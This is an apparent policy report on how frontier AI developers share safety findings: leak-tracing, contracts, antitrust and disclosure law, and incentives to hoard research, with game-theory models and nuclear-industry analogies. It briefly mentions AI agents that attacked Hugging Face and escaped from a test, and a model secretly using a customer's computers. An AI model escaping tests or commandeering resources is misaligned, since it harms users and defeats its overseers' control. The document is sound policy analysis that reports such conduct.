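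**Marked copies** help trace leaked text. A can give each reader a slightly different version, then compare a leaked passage with its records to see whose copy it came from. A can also put a long random string in the file. If B's model later completes that string, the file probably got into its training data. Neither technique works on someone who explains the document's method in their own words, and a careful thief would remove the string.

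**Contract damages** are most useful when B has broken a clear rule, for instance by letting a sixth person read the file. A then doesn't have to prove where an idea came from. But A may still struggle to show how much money a rival's more honest model has cost it. The companies can agree on a sum in advance, though some courts won't enforce one far out of proportion to the likely loss.

**Trade-secret claims** can lead to stronger remedies, because a court can order B to stop using the method as well as to pay. A lawsuit can also force B to hand over research records and internal messages that A could not get by itself. But A has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret, and in the United States it is lawful to discover someone else's secret independently. A and B would therefore still dispute where B got the idea, and B's sealed research could settle this. A case could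 also last for years, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

**Expulsion** is quicker, and a ring can set a lower standard of proof than a court would, but that also makes mistakes more likely. In the example of the obvious method, a ring that expelled B because of the resemblance alone would be wrong about three times in four. In a ring of six, every expulsion also deprives the other five of a source of warnings. Suspending a member during an investigation would be a better first step. An assessor that both companies trust could compare B's sealed research and training records with A's account, without showing either company the other's files. The assessor would need much deeper access than a document review requires.

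These remedies will deter people from copying files or breaking clear rules, but none works well when someone uses an idea they remember. Before sharing an item, A should ask whether it could tolerate B using that item without permission. With a jailbreak, the worst likely outcome is that B tests its models more thoroughly than A intended, so A can usually accept the risk as long as B keeps the attack secret. If a training method took a year to develop and gives A a real lead, A would do better to license it openly or show it only to an assessor that builds no models.

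## What competition law permits and what disclosure laws require

Developers that share safety documents with rivals can break competition law even if they keep the material secure and obey every rule on its use. Under competition law (antitrust law in the United States), companies are supposed to decide separately what to sell, when, and at what price. If two developers know each other's plans, each can slow down or charge more without worrying that the other will take its customers. Other laws require developers to disclose some safety documentation, but mainly to the public and regulators.

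### How a safety purpose counts

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most harmful kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", which means deciding whether the exchange harms competition more than it helps it.

A safety purpose can help a company under this test, but it isn't an excuse. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably prevents courts from offsetting harm to competition with benefits of another kind,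 such as safety.

The companies therefore do better to argue that their cooperation improves what customers can buy. A model that resists jailbreaks is a better product, so helping rivals fix their filters can count as a benefit to competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. The doctrine would easily cover a promise not to publish a jailbreak until every member had repaired its filters, but a promise not to release new models is much harder to describe as a minor part of some other project.

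EU law can reach less formal conduct because Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition and trade bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that enforcers can therefore act against an exchange of information without proving an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a single disclosure can be enough, even if one company only listens. The law presumes that the listener will take account of what it heard if it stays in the market. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement by showing that it produces real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place.

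The Commission fined several carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Clubic puts the fine at about a billion dollars. AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed not to exceed a shared safety standard. Roger Alford, a law professor and former official in the US antitrust division, told Clubic that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose developers to similar accusations.

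### A jailbreak, a release date and a delay

Information is competitively sensitive when it helps a company predict or influence what a rival will do in the market. Common examples are prices, costs, output, customers and strategic plans. Sharing it is riskier when it is private, recent, detailed and about the future, and when only a few companies sell the product. There are few frontier developers, so even a small private exchange about their plans could affect much of the market.

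Northmoor, the invented developer, could communicate with its rivals in three ways that carry very different risks:

| What Northmoor does | Likely effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sends rivals a jailbreak so that they can test their filters | Rivals' products become safer | Low |
| Privately tells rivals when it will release a model | Rivals can time their own launches to match, or delay them if they see no threat | High |
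| Agrees with rivals to postpone their next releases | Customers wait longer for better models | Highest |

A warning about a jailbreak resembles the technical warnings about cyber threats that US authorities approved in 2014. Mondaq would treat model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques similarly. But leaving a launch plan in the warning would still be a legal problem.

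The release date has no comparable safety use, since a rival doesn't need it to fix a filter. Sharing the date with an outside auditor that builds no models is much less risky than telling a rival. The date stops being sensitive once Northmoor announces it publicly.

An agreement to delay releases carries the most legal risk because it restricts output directly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as such a restriction. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose. He thought the developers should have emphasised shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. That would change the substance of the agreement if each company followed the protocol and then chose its own release date,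 but not if everyone understood that the protocol existed to delay releases.

Northmoor can postpone its own model without asking anyone. It can also show rivals evidence of a danger and let each decide separately what to do. This is the safest way to share a finding that might justify a delay, but it won't help if every company thinks a delay is wise but none will go first.

Developers can be sued even over public statements. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for coordinated pacing, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but allege an unlawful agreement to slow development. Their complaint relies on Amodei's statement and on alleged public endorsements by executives at competing developers.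 A complaint is only an accusation, and several companies can support the same policy without agreeing to carry it out, but defending such a case could still be expensive.

### Why an intermediary doesn't remove the risk

Rivals can't avoid these rules by sending their secrets through an intermediary. If the intermediary gives each developer the others' release plans, the developers learn as much as they would by talking directly. EU law can also punish the intermediary. In 2015, the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped chemical makers run cartels but sold no chemicals itself.

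Recent American cases concern software that recommends prices. In July 2026, the Third Circuit federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through a shared program. Legal 500 reports that the court relied on allegations that each hotel supplied current, private data on prices and occupancy, knowing that the others did the same. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

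Mayer Brown thinks both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information, and calls this a bright line. Legal 500 is more cautious, because the two cases involved different allegations and arguments on appeal. Regulators are acting on the same concern. In September, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar a property manager from using algorithms that rely on other landlords' sensitive data. The UK's competition authority is investigating whether hotel chains shared information through a data provider.

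An assessor such as METR also pools private information from several developers, but this carries little risk if it doesn't pass the information on. In the four-company pilot, the developers learned nothing about one another beyond what METR published. Telling OpenAI when Google planned to release a model would have created a serious problem, whatever METR's reason.

Combining the data also helps only when readers can't separate it again. US agencies had a safe harbour for surveys of healthcare prices and wages until they withdrew it in 2023. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be over three months old, and each published figure had to cover at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. The safe harbour never covered AI, but under the same rule a report on four developers would have fallen short of the minimum of five.

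A shared safety body can also harm competition by keeping a company out. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement carries less of this risk if members share warnings but each company decides on its own releases. Published admission criteria would also reduce the risk, especially if companies could appeal a refusal.

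### US guidance and the cybersecurity exemption

Official US guidelines on collaboration between competitors, published in 2000, included safety zones for some arrangements. The two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, the agencies said the guidelines were no longer reliable for modern markets.

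On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, and specifically whether "information and data sharing" needs more explanation. The comment period closed in May, and aicentral later noted that the agencies had issued no replacement guidance. In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering an update. In mid-November, most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still saw value in updated guidance.

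Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Stanley Woodward, who was leading the department's antitrust division, said in September that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A group formed to share safety documents could submit its list of shareable items, its admission rules and its use restrictions for review. The answer would be useful to all its members, though it wouldn't bind a private plaintiff. According to Mondaq, courts may find agency guidance persuasive, but the agencies can only promise how they will use their own powers.

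The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection because it exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange technical information about cyber threats and defences. The exemption would probably cover the network addresses of people trying to steal model weights. It applies less clearly to a jailbreak that extracts advice on biological weapons, because that attack may not threaten the security of any computer system.

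The Act has also become an unreliable basis for a permanent arrangement. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, it expired on 30 September 2025 and Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026, but only until 30 September 2026. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives then approved an extension to 11 December 2026. Industry groups want a long-term renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

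Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint research project are liable only for actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust case. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial for agreements on the pace of AI development.

### A proposed exemption for AI safety

Supporters of an AI exemption have modelled their proposals on the 2015 Act. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described an exemption drafted by the Law Reform Institute and argued that many AI risks also call for quick exchanges of information. U.S. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a similar exemption to the annual defence bill. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a revised version as a separate bill on 23 July.

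The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information about a listed risk in good faith, or that agree to delay or limit AI work to reduce such a risk. The listed risks include theft by a hostile state, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over a model.

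The conditions on sharing are fairly strict:

- The exchange must have security as its "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part serving any other purpose.
- A recipient must use the material for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. A clean team behind an information barrier would be one way to do this.
- A company that claims the exemption in court must prove that it acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.
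- The exemption for sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information.

Under these terms, Northmoor could send a jailbreak to rivals with much less legal risk. It might also share its training method for reducing deception, since deception can weaken human control of a model. But a rival that used the method mainly to improve its products would lose the exemption. Northmoor should therefore keep the limits on use that it would want for commercial reasons, and record why it shared each item.

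The bill's rules on delays are much looser. Companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice before they started, describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They wouldn't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or time limit. Customers could still sue over an agreement that the antitrust exemption didn't cover, but they might never learn of it because the notice would be exempt from public disclosure.

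This part of the bill is broader than its sponsors' description suggests. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) mentions delays to the deployment of "high-risk AI models". The text also covers limits on development, training, testing and evaluation, and doesn't restrict these limits to high-risk models. Limiting a dangerous test may be justified, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from one. But an agreement to test less would normally weaken a safety claim.

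Latta's version required notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department, and would have removed the exemption if either determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or in an unreasonably anticompetitive way. The Senate bill leaves out the FTC and lets the Attorney General seek an injunction if the companies can't prove their case, or if the government shows that the arrangement is reasonably likely to increase security risks overall.

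Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill, which Schiff's office says would cover sharing through the Frontier Model Forum. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that the text had been added to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) confirmed that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

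### Could an exemption shelter collusion?

Amodei wants the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson distrusts companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He says the regulation would create barriers that protect established companies from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He called this his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries in Congress.

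These critics may be right about the danger even if they are wrong about the companies' motives. A group of large developers could sincerely fear an accident and also benefit if nobody released a better model for a year. Outsiders would struggle to tell how much each motivated the group. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures.

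Several former officials think the companies don't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq. OpenAI took the same view of its own safety talks with rivals. The EU's competition chief argued in September that competition reduces the risks from AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

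The best argument for an exemption is that agency officials can't stop private lawsuits. A company's lawyers might advise against sharing a useful warning because a customer could sue for triple damages, even if the customer would probably lose. Tim Schnabel, who leads the Law Reform Institute, says that such uncertainty deters cooperation. The proposed exemption would reduce the risk, but companies would still have to prove in court that they qualified, and it wouldn't protect them from EU law.

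Congress could deal with much of the problem by treating exchanges of jailbreaks and incident reports separately from agreements to delay models. The exchanges are useful and do little harm to competition, so a narrow exemption for them seems reasonable. Agreements to delay models need much more scrutiny. Congress could require each one to have government approval and an expiry date, and require its existence to be made public even if the technical reason has to stay secret.

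### The EU's ring for regulators

Under AI safety laws, the public gets one version of a document and a regulator gets a fuller one. The laws also specify who must keep the fuller version secret.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Developers that don't sign it must meet the Act's requirements another way.

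Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office two main documents. The safety and security framework explains how the developer manages risk across its models, and should reach the Office within five business days of the developer confirming it. A model report explains why the risks from a particular model are acceptable, and is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The Office receives both documents unredacted, except for any redactions to a model report that national security law requires.

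The Code asks developers to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Developers can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to keep trade secrets confidential.

Under the Code, signatories should also have independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched properly and can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators need enough access and information to do the tests, but the Code doesn't entitle them to everything the AI Office receives.

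These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies more on publication. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

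A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These requirements are a useful check on careless or dishonest redactions but, like METR's criteria, they don't cover evidence the developer never put in the document.

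Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries and reports, though the office can pass them to other parts of government.

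California's regulator sees less of a developer's reasoning than the EU's AI Office does, because it gets a summary of the internal risk assessment, while the AI Office gets a full model report.

New York's RAISE Act, in the amended form that takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. The main difference for confidential sharing is a shorter deadline, which gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

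| Law | What the public receives | What goes to a regulator | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Summaries, where necessary to manage the risk | Full framework and model reports, incident reports, and technical documents on request | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | January 2026 |
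| New York's RAISE Act | Framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports | January 2027 |

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could override all three states' laws. The bill, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said it would bring the three states' frontier laws under federal control.

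Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

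### Auditors and the White House accord

The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. A register could help developers and regulators avoid auditors with bad records. Auditors would still need another law or a contract to give them the right to see an unredacted risk report.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. CNA reports that the companies and officials set dates for some of the accord's promises at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to computer systems. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

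These milestones don't specify which documents the auditor will see, what it can publish or whether it will report to the government. The accord would be much stronger if each company published its auditor's terms of access, including any right the company has to redact the findings.

### Does any law require sharing with a rival?

The EU rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a developer to send its confidential risk reports or incident records to a competitor. The closest requirement is in the EU AI Act, which makes developers give technical information to companies that build their models into products. Some of those companies also train competing models, as Microsoft does while selling products that use OpenAI's. The Act entitles them to learn what the model can do and where its limits are, but not to read the developer's full case that the model is safe.

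Incident reports also reach rivals slowly, if at all. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of the reports, anonymised and combined. A developer could learn of a weakness a year after another company reported it, without enough detail to find the same weakness in its own model. A useful warning would have to come from the company that reported it, which is not required to give one.

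## Why commercial incentives make these arrangements fail

No law makes a frontier developer warn its rivals, and developers still control much of what outside assessors see. Confidential sharing therefore lasts only while each company thinks it is better off taking part. Commercial incentives can spoil it in six ways:

- A developer withholds findings that others could use.
- It shares only the findings that flatter it.
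- It avoids looking for risks that it would have to report.
- It takes other companies' warnings and gives none in return.
- It leaves when an assessor's findings turn bad.
- It chooses assessors who need its goodwill.

Current and former staff have described companies withholding research and discouraging awkward papers. There is less evidence of the other failures, and most of it also fits an innocent explanation.

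### Safety hoarding

"Safety hoarding" means keeping important safety research secret for commercial reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay that uses the term, suggests several motives. Reliable models sell better, and a company that expects stricter laws may want to be ready before its rivals. It may also wait to announce a method until the public cares more about safety. If a method makes models safer but costs too much to use, the company may hide it so that nobody asks why its own products lack it. Rivals that could afford the method then never hear of it.

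Insiders give conflicting accounts of how much safety research AI companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he thought he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met such pushback on several projects. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A member of Anthropic's technical staff said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything.

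These accounts show that companies keep some safety research to themselves, but not why. Papers take time to write, some findings would help attackers, and routine engineering may not seem worth publishing. According to the essay, such reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work. An unpublished method could also reach rivals privately. One former OpenAI employee said breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

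A commenter on the essay doubted that companies would gain much by hoarding research on catastrophic risk, because everyone bears that risk and a customer has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that adds slightly less of it. The author replied that this research overlaps with the safety work that customers value. A model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes costs that customer money, and the same behaviour could be an early sign of something much worse. If so, companies have most reason to hoard the methods that solve both problems.

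### What driverless-car companies said about crash data

Better evidence comes from companies that develop autonomous vehicles. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 about records of crashes and near-crashes. All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One complained that test cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area kept collecting the same data.

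The interviewees were mostly unwilling to share data because a rival could learn from it which situations their company considers dangerous, how it builds its machine-learning systems and where its cars fail. The records could also show who might be legally liable. Even labels can be valuable. For example, one team had worked out that a person lying on the ground was a good sign of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist, and a competitor could copy that idea without seeing the team's software. Another interviewee's company had employed 600 to 700 people to label data.

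The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One said that "everybody is hoping they have the only dataset that has all the secret information". A company that believes it is ahead will expect to lose from an equal exchange. Some interviewees accepted that nobody was ahead in everything, so trades could still benefit both sides.

Privacy was a smaller problem than earlier research had suggested. Companies already blurred faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues thought privacy might be partly an excuse for not sharing. Frontier developers could likewise have secure enclaves that work well and still refuse to put anything useful in them.

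The study is limited because the researchers found participants through personal networks, interviewed only people with a Western viewpoint and did not watch them work. Cars also differ from AI models, because buyers already demand safety and companies can't deploy driverless cars widely until they demonstrate it. AI developers may become more secretive over time if customers start choosing models for their safety, since developers will then have more reason to make models safe but also to keep their methods secret.

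### Flattering results and tests nobody runs

A company can publish a lot and still give a misleading picture. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might make Gemini look worse than its rivals. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Holding back a problem until there is a solution delays warnings about the problems that most need outside help. But developers do sometimes disclose bad news, as Anthropic did about its biological-weapons filters.

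It is hard to tell whether companies are avoiding tests that might reveal bad news. A duty to report only known risks gives them a reason to, because a company that skips a test has nothing to disclose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition leads developers to neglect rare catastrophes but not everyday faults. A company will win customers by stopping its model from inventing facts, but it may never be able to show that it prevented a very unlikely disaster. The paper cites press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release.

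Those reports are good evidence of haste but weak evidence of deliberate ignorance, because a team with too little time and a team that doesn't want to know will both produce a thin test. The companies' promises are similarly ambiguous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. However, some companies may do more than they promise, and methods for finding unknown risks are still immature.

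Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. Under such a policy, one company's lower standards can justify another's. Sharing could then reduce safety, because a developer that learns of a rival's weak safeguards might relax its own instead of helping the rival improve.

### Free riders, leavers and friendly assessors

A company that receives warnings from others can spend less on finding faults itself. If every company does this, there are fewer warnings to share. Gordon and colleagues (2003) showed that this kind of free riding could lead companies to invest too little in cybersecurity.

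*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result. In its model, two companies choose how much to invest in security and how much to tell each other, then set their prices. When one company shares or invests more, the other does the same. Sharing is also more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes, though one might expect the opposite from fierce rivals.

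This happens partly because customers trust both products more, which increases demand, and partly because the companies compete less on price. The first effect could apply to AI if customers worry about the technology in general. The second would worry a competition authority. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that a body seeking the best outcome for society would have to offer companies extra incentives to share enough. Their result therefore suggests that some sharing can survive competition, but not that companies will share as much as they should.

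Outsiders can't tell whether any member of the Frontier Model Forum is a free rider. The Forum may know, and members could reasonably stop sending warnings to a company that never sends any.

Companies can also escape the burdens of taking part by leaving. METR's four-company pilot let companies leave silently, though there is no evidence that any company used this to bury bad findings. Companies also leave for better reasons. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, had passed the company's reports to third parties, which it believed included potential competitors. It eventually cut ties with CERT. A rule that punished every departure would also punish companies with complaints like this.

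Assessors have commercial interests too, even when they take no money, because they need companies to give them access. METR acknowledges that this influenced its pilot. A reader commented under METR's summary of the pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". A developer can benefit from this without bribing or threatening anyone, by inviting back the assessors it found easiest to work with.

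### How long two rivals will keep sharing

A simple model shows when free riding destroys an exchange. In each round, which might last three months, developers A and B decide separately whether to share their findings or withhold them. The figures are units of benefit:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A withholds | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

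Two companies deciding once whether to share their safety findings face a prisoner's dilemma. A company does best by withholding while its rival shares, because it gains the rival's findings and keeps its own private. Withholding is the better choice whatever the rival does, since it scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival shares and 2 instead of 1 if the rival withholds. Both companies therefore withhold and score 2, although each would score 3 if both shared.

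Companies that expect to meet again may behave differently. Suppose that A and B share until one catches the other withholding, and then never share again. Let q be the chance of catching a company in any round when it withholds. Let δ (delta) be how many units now a company considers one unit in the next round to be worth, so one unit in the round after that is worth δ².

By withholding for one round, a company gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If its rival catches it, the company gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Those losses of 1 are worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The company suffers them only with probability q, so it will keep sharing if:

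1 ≤ qδ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 − δ ≤ qδ, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

A company that plans to withhold in every round until its rival catches it faces the same condition.

| Chance of detection in a round (q) | Lowest δ at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.95 |

δ depends partly on patience. It also depends on whether the company expects a next round at all. For example, a company might value next round's benefits at 95 per cent of this round's, and think there is an 80 per cent chance that the arrangement will last that long. Its δ would be 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. It would keep sharing if its rival always detected withholding, but not if the chance of detection were only 20 per cent. For sharing to last, the chance would have to be about 32 per cent.

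Developers can't easily tell when a rival withholds a safety warning, because they don't know what the rival has found. A developer may discover months later that a rival had known about a jailbreak, or it may never find out. An auditor with access to both companies' research records could make detection much more likely. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes confidential audits of this kind to certify that a company shares enough of its critical safety work.

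Mistaken accusations also make sharing harder to sustain. If honest companies face a false accusation with probability f in each round, and any accusation ends the exchange for good, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + q − 2f). With q at 20 per cent and f at 5 per cent, it rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Once f reaches half of q, no company is patient enough to keep sharing. Ending the exchange permanently is therefore a poor response to weak evidence, even though the threat of doing so helps keep companies honest.

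### When an early lead decides the race

The model assumes that withholding gains a company one unit, however many times it does it, and that both companies are still competing next round. In a race, an early lead might decide who wins. Let x be the expected value of the extra lead from withholding for one round. The temptation grows from 1 to 1 + x, and the threshold becomes:

δ ≥ (1 + x)/(1 + x + q)

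If x is 4, δ must be at least 0.83 even when detection is certain, and at least 0.96 when the chance of detection, q, is 20 per cent. A company that expects this round to settle the race has a δ close to zero, so the threat of losing future warnings won't influence it.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moves it 1.5. After ten rounds, a company that always chose unsafe development would be at 15, and a rival that always chose safe development would be at 10. The company that finishes behind gets no share of the prize. The game does not model sharing, but a developer could fall behind in the same way if it spent time preparing warnings for a rival that used them and shared none in return.

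Executives may act this way even if no such prize exists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that industry leaders describe artificial general intelligence in existential terms, and argues that these beliefs affect competition whether or not they are correct. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, and that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

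The sharing model also leaves out a reason for rivals to slow development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

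The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race without limit, because each firm does better by slowing down. At levels in between, the firms could settle into either racing or restraint. Self-interested companies can therefore restrain themselves without a government or a contract if the danger is large enough. But restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, since one can build a larger lead before the other responds.

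The firms in that model know how large the risk is, while real developers disagree about it. A company worried about a danger has a selfish reason to share evidence that it is real, because the evidence could persuade a rival to slow down in its own interest. A company also loses little by warning rivals about an attack that works on everyone's models, as with the exchange on adversarial distillation. The prisoner's dilemma describes the sharing of training methods much better than the sharing of these warnings.

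### Why nuclear operators help one another

Anyone who argues that these arrangements will fail has to explain why some industries do share safety information. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the nuclear industry responded by establishing the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to help utilities run their plants more safely. INPO's leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that by April and May many in the industry had seen the need for a way to "help each other focus on safety", according to an NRC transcript.

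The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) accredits operators, sends experienced people to inspect one another's plants and pools data on incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that serious incidents have since declined sharply, and that insurers have kept more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to other insurers. Because insurers had money at stake, their willingness to keep more risk is useful evidence that plants became safer. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from INPO, since the Three Mile Island accident also changed regulation and how operators trained their staff.

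Utilities had several reasons to join INPO. The public would blame the whole industry for another accident, and members would also share some of the cost. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, a federal liability law, had made the operators one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, confirms part of this. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join INPO.

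The NRC was the other source of pressure. It could license plants, inspect them and fine their operators, so a utility that ignored its peers still had to deal with the government. But the NRC (2019) said in reply to a records request that its agreement with INPO gave it no access to the operating-experience reports on INPO's network. Operators could therefore describe a mistake to their peers without sending the same report to the agency that might fine them.

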